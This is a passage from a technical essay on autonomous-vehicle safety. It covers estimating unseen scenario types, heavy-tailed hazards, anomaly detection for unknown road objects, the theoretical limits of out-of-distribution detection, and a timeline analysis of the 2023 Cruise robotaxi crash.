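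### How finely to divide situations

All these estimates depend on what counts as a type. If engineers describe each trip by its exact date, route and traffic, every trip is a singleton and the estimated unseen mass is 100%. If they classify every trip as "driving", the estimate is zero.

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, show how easily a change of categories can close a gap on paper. They searched the highD recordings for ten kinds of scenario, such as a vehicle cutting in, and found at least one in progress about 75% of the time. Adding an eleventh category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", raised the coverage to 100%. (The ego vehicle is the one whose situation the scenario describes.) For a motorway this may be perfectly sensible, since an empty lane is an ordinary situation. But any leftover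 becomes covered once somebody gives it a broad enough name, whether or not anybody has looked at what it contains.

As Pal and colleagues note, merging states can only raise their counts, so the estimate from a coarse division is a lower bound for the estimate from a finer one. If the estimate is already too high with a rough list of types, a more detailed list will not lower it.

A sensible rule is to treat two situations as separate types whenever the car should respond differently to them. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives an example where this is hard. In one scene, a person rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and the car should stop, let them cross and drive on. In the other, a worker at roadworks holds a similar sign on a loose pole, and the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign,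 so engineers will record them as separate types only if they already know that it matters whether the pole is fixed to the ground.

### New kinds under old labels

Good-Turing estimation counts a surprise only if it is recorded as new. Roßberg and colleagues' network assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, however far away, so a vehicle doing something unprecedented would be counted as performing a familiar manoeuvre. Hauer and colleagues recognise the same weakness in an earlier dataset, whose creators sorted every recording into six hand-defined types.

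*Coverage Driven Metrics* (2020) describes a self-driving test vehicle that had trouble when it first met kangaroos in Australia. Its software estimated the distance to an animal by assuming that the animal's feet were on the ground, which is false when a kangaroo jumps. A log that recorded the kangaroo as "animal" would show nothing new. The missing category was an animal in mid-air, and it mattered only to the distance calculation.

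If half the new types get old labels in this way, the count of singletons should have been 80 instead of 40, and a new type turns up once in 625 trips instead of once in 1,250. Engineers can estimate the shortfall by having people re-examine a random sample of trips without seeing the software's labels. The reviewers will miss some types too, but probably not the same ones as the software. Sensor glitches can inflate the count, since each can create a singleton that corresponds to nothing on the road.

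### How bad the next surprise will be

According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the question under ISO 21448 is whether the likelihood of an unknown scenario "leading to hazardous behaviour" is sufficiently small. Unseen mass includes every new type of situation, whether it is a strange hat or a collapsed bridge. Most new situations are harmless, so unseen mass gives only an upper limit on the likelihood of hazardous ones.

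The gap between the limit and the requirement can be very large. Suppose the trips in the example average 10 km, so that a new type turns up every 12,500 km. To stay within one harmful event per 100 million km, at most one in 8,000 encounters with a new type may end in harm, even if known types cause none. By the 3/p rule, a company would need about 24,000 harmless first encounters to support a claim that harm is this rare. Its log might contain a few hundred, mostly with common types encountered in the first weeks.

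Pal and colleagues propose a risk-weighted version of blind-spot mass, which multiplies each state's probability by a weight for its consequences. In their illustration, a fall has a weight of 1 and walking has a weight of 0.2. The weights help decide which rare but known states need more data. A state nobody has seen would have to get the highest weight as a precaution.

### The heavy tail

Two systems can have the same total risk but benefit very differently from a repair. Suppose one has a single hazard that occurs once per million km, while the other has a thousand hazards that each occur once per billion km. Both encounter a hazard once per million km on average. If engineers fix the first hazard each system encounters, they remove all the risk from the one-hazard system but only a thousandth of it from the other.

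Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, makes this argument with larger numbers. Two cars each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and each completes a billion miles of testing:

| | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Result of testing | Each kind seen about ten times | About 1% of kinds seen |
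| After fixing every kind seen | With luck, no surprises left | One surprise per 1.01 million miles |

A distribution like the second car's has a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of the probability belongs to events that are individually very rare. If road hazards are distributed this way, a company can spend years driving its cars and fixing failures without making the cars much safer. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, see this as a problem for ISO 21448, which depends on developers being able to find enough scenarios to reach acceptable risk before release. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of them may be too expensive even if possible in principle.

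Koopman's numbers are hypothetical, and the slide that introduces the heavy tail has a question mark after the term. A company can check whether its own tail is heavy by counting singletons, the kinds of surprise it has seen only once. In Koopman's example, each car meets about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. Almost none of the first car's are singletons, because each kind recurs about ten times, while about 990 of the second car's are. Dividing those 990 by the distance gives one new kind per 1.01 million miles, the same rate that remains in the example after all the repairs. A company that logs its surprises by kind can therefore estimate how much risk would be left if it fixed everything it has found, as long as each kind is equally dangerous and the repairs work.

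Neither condition is safe to assume. Koopman notes that retraining does not always cure a known problem, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. But one repair can remove many hazards at once. If engineers respond to a kangaroo by correcting the distance estimate for anything that leaves the ground, they also fix the error for leaping deer and bouncing balls that the fleet has never encountered. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that generalising from observed cases to whole classes will help. How heavy the tail is in practice thus depends on the repairs as well as the hazards on the road, since ten good repairs are enough for a thousand hazards with ten underlying causes.

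*Coverage Driven Metrics* recommends tracking the rate of new surprises, but warns that a very low rate shows only that further searching yields little for the effort, not that the company's list is complete. A million miles without a new surprise is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to three per million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week could meet a dozen new kinds of surprise every week.

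## Unknown objects: what open-world perception can detect

A fleet can count new kinds of object only if something detects that they are new, and a car on the road has to detect this before it reaches them. Computer-vision researchers have worked on this since about 2012. Their software addresses gaps in the perception labels, but it does not determine what the car should do next, which was the problem with the label "other" at Tempe.

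Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a mattress has fallen off a van into the middle lane of a motorway. The approaching car's software has 19 classes, including road, car, truck, person and traffic sign. None of them fits, so an ordinary detector may classify the mattress as a truck or as part of the road.

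### Four tasks and one mattress

Researchers have turned this problem into several tasks with confusingly similar names.

| Task | What the software has to do | Output for the mattress |
|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | Name the known class in a picture, or reject the picture | "None of these", if somebody has already cropped the picture to the mattress |
| Open-world detection | Find known and unknown objects, and learn the unknown ones later | A box marked "unknown", and in a later version a box marked "mattress" |
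| Open-vocabulary detection | Find whatever the user names in words | A box marked "mattress" if the user typed that word |
| Anomaly segmentation | Mark the pixels or lidar points that fit no known class | A mattress-shaped patch with no name |

Open-set recognition is the oldest of these. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open World Object Detection*, describe its central idea, open space risk. Let f(x) be 1 if the software assigns input x to a known class and 0 if it rejects it. Let O be the open space, the region far from every training example, and S the whole space of possible inputs. Then

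open space risk = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

An ordinary classifier never rejects an input, and its training examples occupy a tiny part of the space, so its open space risk is close to 1. An open-set classifier is designed to lower this risk while still classifying known objects correctly. However, the formula weights all unfamiliar inputs equally, even though a car is much more likely to encounter a mattress than a screen of random dots.

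Open-world detection adds two requirements. The software must find an unknown object in a full scene, and it must learn the new class once a person has labelled some examples, without forgetting the old classes. The usual benchmark introduces the 80 classes of COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, 20 at a time. Many papers address only the first requirement and call the task open-set object detection.

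Open-vocabulary detectors have no fixed list of classes, but they still need someone to name what to look for. They convert images and phrases into vectors in a shared space and look for regions that match the user's phrase. Zohar, Lozano and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open World Object Detection in the Era of Foundation Models* that such detectors have no built-in way to find an object whose name they are not given. The missing category is now missing from the user's list instead of the model's labels. A generic phrase such as "a photo of an object" is a partial remedy, but it leaves open what counts as an object.

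### How software can notice something it has no class for

The simplest method is to distrust the classifier when it is unsure. For each pixel, a segmentation network computes a raw score, or logit, for every class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(class c) = e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_k), with the sum running over all classes k.

The software flags a pixel if its largest probability falls below a threshold. But softmax discards useful information about how large the logits are. Suppose there are three classes, and a pixel on the mattress has a logit of 1 for "truck" and −3 for each of the others. The evidence for a truck is weak, but softmax gives "truck" a probability of 96% because the evidence for the other classes is even weaker.

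A threshold on the logits avoids this. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models*, Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025) group the pixels of a street scene into five clusters by the similarity of their features, and declare a whole cluster unknown if more than 30% of its pixels have no logit above 1.5. The mattress pixel would count towards that 30%.

Another method asks whether a region contains a complete object of any kind, a property that researchers call objectness. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, take the boxes that a standard detector proposes and examine the activations z in its last hidden layer. For each box they compute

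(sum of |z_i| over all neurons) / (number of neurons with z_i > 0).

This number tends to be higher for objects than for background, whether or not the detector knows their class, but it is also high for small fragments and for boxes at the edge of the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore feed it into a small classifier, along with the detector's confidence and the size and position of the box. High objectness with low confidence indicates an unknown object. The classifier trains in minutes, but it needs several hundred images in which people have labelled the unknown objects too.

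RbA, short for "rejected by all", relies on networks that divide a scene into overlapping regions. The network makes about 100 proposals, each consisting of a region and a guess at its class. The proposals need not cover the whole image. If the road proposal stops at the edge of a mattress and no other proposal covers the space, the software marks the gap as an anomaly. The method fails when a proposal classifies the mattress as a truck with high confidence.

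Likelihood-ratio methods compare two explanations of the same pixel:

score = p(features | unknown object) / p(features | known class).

Suppose a mattress and a vintage car both have features that are rare among known objects, with a probability of 0.001 each. A method that uses only this probability treats them alike. If a model of unknown objects gives those features a probability of 0.02 for the mattress and 0.0005 for the car, dividing by 0.001 gives ratios of 20 and 0.5, and only the mattress stands out. The model of unknown objects is hard to build because nobody has a sample of all unknown objects. Developers train it on stand-ins, typically objects cut out of other photographs and pasted onto street scenes.

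Vision-language models can give a second opinion. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, in four steps:

1. A segmentation network finds the road, and the software fills in the road's outline.
2. Every gap inside the outline that the network did not mark as road becomes a candidate.
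3. CLIP compares the candidate with 19 phrases, one for each known class, and optionally with general ones such as "an unexpected object on the road".
4. If one of the 19 phrases receives a probability above 0.8, the software dismisses the candidate. Otherwise it marks it as an anomaly.

CLIP is used here mainly to remove false alarms, such as cars that leave gaps in the road. If it misclassifies the mattress as a car, it removes a correct alarm. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP at an earlier stage, to train the segmentation network so that its features match CLIP's representation of the known class names. This makes the network less likely to mistake an unusual cloud or tree for an anomaly.

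All these methods look for things that are unfamiliar in themselves. But familiar things can also be dangerous in combination, as with the hospital beds in Panama. A traffic cone, for example, is normal at the roadside but a hazard in the middle of a lane. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) addresses this by moving ordinary street objects onto the road in more than 6,000 artificial training images. The network has to learn that the position is wrong, since the object's texture matches the rest of the scene.

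### What the scores measure

Unknown recall is the share of labelled unknown objects that the software finds. Precision is the share of its "unknown" detections that are correct. Suppose 100 test images contain 50 unknown objects. A detector that proposes one box per image and finds 20 of the objects has a recall of 40% and a precision of 20%. If it proposes 100 boxes per image and finds 40, its recall doubles to 80%, but its precision drops to 0.4%. A comparison based on recall alone would rank the 100-box version higher.

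In *Open-set object detection*, Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on road scenes from OpenImagesRoad, a dataset they built from 228,153 images with 50 known and 113 unknown classes. Two of the detectors, OpenDet and OW-DETR+, had nearly equal recall for unknown objects, at 71.5% and 69.3%, but their average precision for those objects was 9.3 and 0.7 respectively.

Average precision counts both kinds of error. The software ranks its detections by score, and average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve traced as the threshold moves down the ranking. A perfect ranking gets 100, while a random one gets roughly the percentage of anomalies in the data, so the same result can be excellent where anomalies are rare and poor where they are common.

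The third common measure, false positives at 95% recall, is the share of normal pixels that the software wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels. Pixel-based measures give most weight to large, nearby objects. Suppose a mattress too close to avoid covers 20,000 pixels, and another that the car still has time to avoid covers 500. Software that detects all of the first and none of the second still catches 97.6% of the anomalous pixels.

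*Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani, 2022) criticised two measures that were then standard. Both count how often a detector gives an unknown object a known label, at a single threshold. Neither shows how many unknown objects the detector finds, and changing the threshold changed which detector ranked first. When Hosoya and colleagues used average precision instead, specialised detectors did no better than an ordinary one with a simple confidence check.

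Average precision can also understate a detector's value for safety. A detector that draws a box around every mattress but labels each one a truck scores zero for unknown objects. The car may still stop for the obstacle, unless its prediction model predicts that the truck will drive on. Ammar and colleagues therefore score localisation separately. On images containing only unknown objects, their detector OW-DETR++ scored 56.4 for locating objects regardless of label and 9.0 for locating them and labelling them unknown.

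### What counts as an unknown object

All these measures require a list of the unknown objects in each test image, and researchers disagree about what belongs on it. For example, Hosoya and colleagues ask whether a car's tyres are objects. Marking them as unknown could be a mistake or a correct detection. Hosoya and colleagues conclude that "detect any unknown object" is not a well-defined task. Open-set recognition avoids this difficulty because someone has already chosen the image to classify.

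The same detector can score differently depending on how the test images are labelled. Zhang and colleagues relabelled COCO-Mixed, a test set with 433 labelled unknown objects in 897 images. They removed a few ambiguous images, such as a bowl of soup whose vegetables might or might not count as separate objects, and labelled objects that earlier annotators had skipped. The new version, COCO-Open, has 1,853 labelled unknown objects in 890 images. Their own detector's unknown recall was 48.1% on the old labels and 39.2% on the new ones. The 39.2% was the highest of the five detectors they compared on COCO-Open.

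Hosoya and colleagues propose limiting the task to unknown objects within a known super-class. An app for identifying animals, for example, should detect unfamiliar animals and ignore unfamiliar furniture. Ammar and colleagues extend the idea to road scenes with several super-classes, and count any detection outside them as an error. This makes scores comparable but less useful for safety, because every unknown must belong to a kind that somebody has already named. If the super-classes are vehicles, animals and signs, a detector that finds a mattress on the road loses points for it.

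Whether an object is unknown also depends on what the software was trained on. Ammar and colleagues distinguish objects that are absent from the training images from those that appear without a label. The unlabelled objects are easier to detect because the network may have learned what they look like. Large pretrained models make it harder to say what is unknown. Zohar and colleagues doubt that a bench can be unknown to a model trained on a large part of the internet. With little more than a generic prompt, such models reached an unknown recall of 69% on the usual COCO benchmark, nearly saturating it. They did much worse on specialised images, such as hand X-rays and pictures of surgical tools.

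For driving, defining anomalies by the danger they pose seems more useful than defining them by the kind of object they are. Nekrasov and colleagues define an anomaly as an object that may endanger the vehicle or its passengers, especially one on the driving surface, and that does not appear in the training data. Under this definition, a tyre can be an anomaly when it is loose in the lane but not when it is on a passing car. People labelling the data must still recognise the danger.

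### Results from 2025 and 2026

RoadAnomaly, one of the most widely used test sets, consists of 60 images from the internet of animals, rocks, debris and other unexpected things on roads. The table combines results from several papers, and a cell has two values where papers list different results for the same method.

| Method | How it works | Average precision | False positives at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
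| PixOOD | Uses features from a large pretrained vision model | 96.4 | 4.3% |
| OoDDINO | Detects all objects, then suppresses known ones | 95.2 / 87.1 | 2.1% / 4.8% |
| LARAD | Looks for objects in the wrong place | 94.1 | 4.0% |
| UEM | Likelihood ratio | 92.9 | 9.0% |
| RbA | Regions rejected by every class | 90.3 / 85.4 | 4.9% / 6.9% |
| cDNP | Distance from familiar features, without extra training | 85.6 | 9.8% |
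| VL-Anomaly (He and colleagues) | Matches features to class names | 79.2 | 12.9% |
| Yan and Elger | Gaps in the road checked by CLIP, without extra training | 75.6 | 28.9% |
| Nayal and colleagues | Clusters with low logits, without extra training | 50.0 | 61.6% |
| Largest softmax probability | Simple confidence threshold | 20.6 | 68.4% |

OoDDINO ranks first in the list that Nayal and colleagues compiled, with an average precision of 95.2 and 2.1% false positives. Mu and colleagues list the same method at 87.1 and 4.8%, and rank PixOOD first. Different versions or training data might explain the gap. With only 60 images, a difference of a few points between two methods means little.

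Detection without extra training can work better than the method of Nayal and colleagues suggests, since cDNP reaches 85.6. Methods that need no extra training may still use knowledge of anomalies. Yan and Elger, for example, build on an earlier method that relies on four of the network's 100 internal queries, which its developers picked because they responded to anomalies. Other methods train on pasted COCO objects. COCO and RoadAnomaly both include animals, so some of the test objects may resemble objects used in training.

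A detector that scores well on one test set can score badly on another. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark whose organisers keep the correct answers secret, includes a set of 100 test images with varied anomalies. On that set, PixOOD's average precision drops from 96.4 to 68.9 and its false-positive rate rises from 4.3% to 54.3%, while LARAD scores 96.6 and 2.5%. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, 100 images with many small obstacles, PixOOD has the higher average precision, at 93.6 to LARAD's 77.8. Mu and colleagues attribute their method's lower score to its reliance on layout, which makes it less sensitive to tiny isolated objects. They also show LARAD raising false alarms over a carriage and distant mountains, which its training scenes did not contain.

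Lidar results are far worse. Nekrasov and colleagues recorded 70 sequences with anomalies, using a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. They used 51 sequences (8,022 scans) for testing and 19 (1,960 scans) for validation. Of the five methods they adapted from camera images, the best was an ensemble, which trains three networks and flags points where they disagree. It had an average precision of 5.2 and a false-positive rate of 58% at 95% recall. RbA, one of the stronger methods on camera images, had an average precision of 0.8 and flagged every normal point at that recall.

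Part of the reason is that only a few dozen of the roughly 100,000 points in a scan belong to an anomaly. If 50 do, a random ranking would score 0.05, so the ensemble is about a hundred times better than chance. At 95% recall, it would still flag some 58,000 normal points to catch 48 anomalous ones. False detections also far outnumber correct ones when whole objects are scored instead of points. The ensemble found 17% of the objects and a simple logit threshold found 26%, but their combined scores imply that the ensemble made about 12 false detections for each correct one, and the threshold about 89.

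The evaluation also covers only the first 50 metres, because the main training dataset has no labels beyond that distance. A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 55 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. The scores therefore cover only detections that would come too late for that car to avoid the mattress on the motorway by braking alone.

### False alarms when anomalies are rare

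On a real road, nearly every frame is free of unknown obstacles, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a detector raises one false alarm per 1,000 frames and the camera takes 10 frames a second. That is one false alarm every 100 seconds, or 36 an hour. If a real unknown obstacle appears once in 10 hours and the detector never misses one, 360 of every 361 alarms are false.

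A car that braked hard at each alarm would be dangerous. In the earlier example, the company could accept one needless braking event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, a million kilometres takes 10,000 hours and produces 360 million frames, so the detector's false-alarm rate would have to be 360,000 times lower. A milder response would allow more false alarms.

Requiring an alarm in three consecutive frames prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors in different frames were independent, because an odd shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will usually still be there a tenth of a second later. With independent errors, three in a row would occur once in a billion frames, or about once in 28,000 hours.

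The published scores cannot be converted into alarms per hour. RoadAnomaly's images are 1280 by 720 pixels, so a false-positive rate of 2.1% means up to about 19,000 wrongly flagged pixels per image on average. The rate is the same whether those pixels form a harmless fringe around the real obstacle or a phantom obstacle in the next lane. Every RoadAnomaly image also contains an anomaly, so the dataset cannot be used to measure how often the software would raise an alarm on an empty road.

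### Whether unseen classes can be detected at all

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing inputs from classes a system never saw in training. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether any algorithm could learn to do this. The learner trains only on known classes, but in use an unknown share π of its inputs comes from other classes. Detection counts as learnable if the learner's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training data grow, for every combination of known and unknown inputs under consideration.

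Their first result is that detection is not learnable if every combination is allowed. A necessary condition is that

lowest total error = (1 − π) × lowest error on known inputs + π × lowest error on unknown inputs.

A single classifier must be able to do its best on known and unknown objects at once, which it can't do if some of them look the same. A pale rectangle 200 metres ahead might be a mattress or a patch of new concrete, and produce the same pixels either way. The best answer depends on how common mattresses are, which the classifier can't learn from training data that contain none.

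Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection can remain unlearnable for a family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension makes learning possible.

Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection is learnable. For standard fully connected networks, when known and unknown data don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible 1280 by 720 colour images has about 6.7 million digits, so the guarantee has no practical value. A more useful condition applies when there are only finitely many possible distributions of known data. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each known distribution, one classifier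 is nearly optimal both on the known data and on every unknown distribution that might accompany it. This depends on which unknowns are possible, so they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability, which matters for planning tests. Uniform learnability means the number of examples needed for a given accuracy can be fixed in advance, while non-uniform learnability means only that some finite number is always enough, with no limit that can be set beforehand.

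| Assumption about known and unknown inputs | Some finite number of examples is enough | The number can be fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | Not in general | Not in general |
| A minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, under the same limit |
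| They do not overlap, and the known inputs form a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the known inputs have a probability density | Yes | No |

Software can detect unknown inputs if every one of them is more than some minimum distance τ from every known input. It can then safely accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. With enough examples, the accepted regions cover nearly all known inputs. This may take a great many examples, since covering a region ten times as wide as τ takes on the order of 10^d examples in d dimensions. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, which reduces the number needed, but nobody knows the right τ for road scenes.

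Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Call each permitted pair of known and unknown distributions a world. A set of inputs is shattered if, for every way of splitting it in two, some permitted world makes one part known and the other unknown. The theorem states that uniform learning is impossible if the permitted worlds can shatter arbitrarily large sets and probability can move freely within the boundaries of each world. The standard argument behind such theorems gives a sketch of the proof:

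1. Suppose a learner promises a small error after m examples, whatever the world. Take a shattered set of 4m inputs.
2. Choose half of them at random to be known. Spread nearly all the known probability evenly over these 2m inputs, and nearly all the unknown probability over the other 2m.
3. The learner sees at most m different known inputs. At least m known inputs remain unseen, mixed with 2m unknown ones. Every split was equally likely, so the examples contain no clue about which is which.
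4. If the learner rejects everything it has not seen, it rejects at least half of the known probability. If it accepts everything, it accepts all the unknown inputs. Any mixture of the two does no better on average than the better of them.

If half the inputs in use are unknown, the average error is therefore at least about 25%, however large m is. At least one world must have an error that high, so the promise fails there. On the road, the unseen known inputs might be new car models and the unknown inputs might be mattresses. Without an assumption about how new cars resemble old ones, experience with old cars is not enough to tell new cars from mattresses.

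Detectors can still work in practice despite the theorem, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that they do because real data have helpful structure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) instead criticises what the detectors compute, arguing that a classifier's confidence reflects how well it can choose among its known classes, not whether the input belongs to any of them. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can be confident about an aeroplane if the picture has a feature that separates cats from dogs. It can also be unsure about a familiar animal. Distances between internal features have the same weakness, because the network learned those features to separate the known classes.

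In one example of this from the lidar data, the network classified a chair on the road as "other vehicle" with high certainty. That may even have been the best answer among its available classes. The 2025 paper finds that larger models, more data and training on artificial outliers do not remove the mismatch. The high scores on RoadAnomaly are evidence that confidence and novelty are often linked for the objects in that set, but they do not show that the link holds for other objects.

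### What a detector can add to a safety argument

A company can measure an anomaly detector's false alarms on ordinary roads, which it can sample representatively. To measure misses, it needs a representative sample of unknown objects, but every test set so far consists mainly of objects that somebody chose. RoadAnomaly contains scenes that people thought worth putting online. Nekrasov and colleagues staged 68 of the 70 lidar sequences, using objects such as a chair and a computer monitor that they had checked against the training labels. They found the other two anomalies by chance during several hours of driving.

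Those two are the closest thing in the dataset to a random sample of the objects that turn up on the road. Even if a detector had caught both, its miss rate could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. By the 3/p rule, showing that it misses fewer than 10% of such objects would take about 30 independent natural encounters without a miss, and showing fewer than 1% would take about 300. A fleet could collect these encounters through the same kind of blind review that can catch mislabelled trips in a driving log, so the sample would not depend on which objects a research team had on hand.

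A safety case can support the claim that the detector finds a stated share of objects like those in the test, at a stated distance and with a measured rate of false alarms. Extending that claim to all unknown objects requires a separate argument that they resemble the tested ones in the features the detector uses. A sheet of clear plastic or a hole in the road is an obvious reason to doubt that resemblance. Safety engineers call such a reason a defeater, and it remains until someone rebuts it with evidence.

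The difference can determine whether the risk is acceptable. If unlisted objects in the lane would cause one harmful event per million kilometres without a detector, a detector that prevents 90% of these events would lower the rate to one per 10 million kilometres. Two natural successes can support a prevention rate of only 22%, which would lower it to one per 1.3 million.

An anomaly detector is also useful after release, because each confirmed alarm may add to the list of triggering conditions and to the count of singletons used in the Good-Turing estimate. That count will omit objects that the detector mistakes for something familiar and hazards that involve no unfamiliar object. For example, even a perfect detector of unknown objects would have flagged nothing before the collision that led to the Cruise crash, because pedestrians and cars are both familiar.

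## Safeguards that do not depend on naming the hazard

Some safeguards protect people from hazards that nobody has identified. A car that drives slowly past a row of parked vans has more time to stop for whatever comes out from between them, whether a child or a loose wheel. Such safeguards still depend on assumptions, and when an assumption is false, the safeguard itself can injure someone.

### Four means of handling uncertainty

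Gansch and Adee distinguish four means of handling uncertainty, adapted from an older scheme for dealing with faults in computer systems. Prevention avoids situations and designs that introduce uncertainty. Removal reduces uncertainty by analysis during development or by observing cars in use. Tolerance keeps the system safe despite the remaining uncertainty, and forecasting estimates how much remains.

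| Means | Example | Effect on a hazard nobody has named |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Restricting the operational design domain | Avoids it if it occurs only in the excluded conditions |
| Removal during development | Hazard analysis | None until the analysis names it |
| Removal during use | Field observation and software updates | Can prevent a repeat, if somebody notices the first case |
| Tolerance | Overlapping sensors, a fallback manoeuvre | Depends on what the car measures and how it responds |
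| Forecasting | Estimating how often something new turns up | Informs the decision to release, but protects nobody directly |

Gansch and Adee put prevention first because it makes other measures unnecessary. Their view of tolerance seems contradictory. They write that a car in open traffic needs tolerance to cope with unforeseen scenarios, but also that tolerance is "hardly able to cope" with ontological uncertainty, because engineers can build in only what they know. For ontological uncertainty, they prefer removal during use.

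Both statements can be true if tolerance works for some unforeseen hazards but not others. A built-in safeguard can act on an unnamed hazard if the hazard changes something the car already measures and the response engineers chose in advance happens to suit it.

### Restricting where and when the car drives

Excluding a condition from the operational design domain also excludes every hazard that occurs only in that condition. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving when pupils are usually picked up and dropped off. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, mentions 19 documented cases of the company's cars illegally passing stopped school buses. The restriction would have reduced the risk from those violations and from any other hazard around schoolchildren, whether or not anyone had listed it, but nobody could have ordered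 a Waymo ride at those times.

A restriction works only if someone can describe its boundary and the car can tell whether it is inside. Koopman and Widen point out that a pilot is supposed to keep an aircraft out of extreme weather, whereas a driverless car has to enforce its own limits. It also needs a safe response when a sudden change puts it outside them. A rule against entering closed roads does not help if the car fails to recognise the closure. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles that June, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

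### The Cruise crash, second by second

The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco tested several kinds of tolerance. Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators and the other a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The table follows Exponent's timeline, with times counted from the moment the taxi hit the pedestrian.

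| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane; this is the last moment at which braking would have avoided contact |
| −0.3 | The software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software detects occupied space ahead and commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
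| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because her body resists the movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman (2024) observes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this makes the crash a case for studying functional insufficiencies.

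### Obstacles without labels

The taxi braked because its sensors showed that the space ahead was occupied, regardless of what occupied it. By then the software had lost track of the pedestrian, so a system that braked only for labelled objects might not have braked. Koopman and Widen describe the opposite design in another robotaxi, which ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had detected the rear half of the bus but ignored it in favour of the front half.

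Braking for occupied space relies on the hazard being solid, returning a signal and standing above the road. It does not work for a hole, and flood water can look like a flat road. Steam and drifting leaves can set off the brakes even when they are harmless.

Braking for unlabelled objects also tends to come late, because software that has no label for an object has little basis for predicting its path and reacts only once the object is in the way. The taxi started braking about half a second too late to avoid the pedestrian, and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

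### Sensors with different weaknesses

Gansch and Adee give overlapping sensors as an example of a tolerant design. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) mention that lens flare can distort a camera image and that manhole covers can cause false radar reflections. A car with both sensors can check one against the other, as long as the hazard does not disrupt both and the software responds sensibly when they disagree.

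In the Cruise crash, the sensors had different weaknesses, as intended. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used to locate the collision could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, because the taxi's body blocked most of their view. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. A second sensor helps only if the software can interpret what it records, and this software could not infer from a view of two legs that somebody was under the car.

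### Limits on speed and force

Driving more slowly would have helped whatever the cause of the danger. Koopman notes that the taxi sped up by about 8 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. It was going about 13.5 mph when she left the lane and later reached 19.1 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so braking from 13.5 mph would have taken half the distance of braking from 19.1 mph. California law already requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the taxi could have followed that rule without anyone having anticipated the Nissan.

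Exponent doubted that the taxi could have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the taxi's last chance to brake came 2.1 seconds after that collision.

Speed limits work only if harm depends mainly on speed and driving slowly is safe, which it may not be on a motorway. They would have done little about the dragging, which happened at no more than 7.7 mph.

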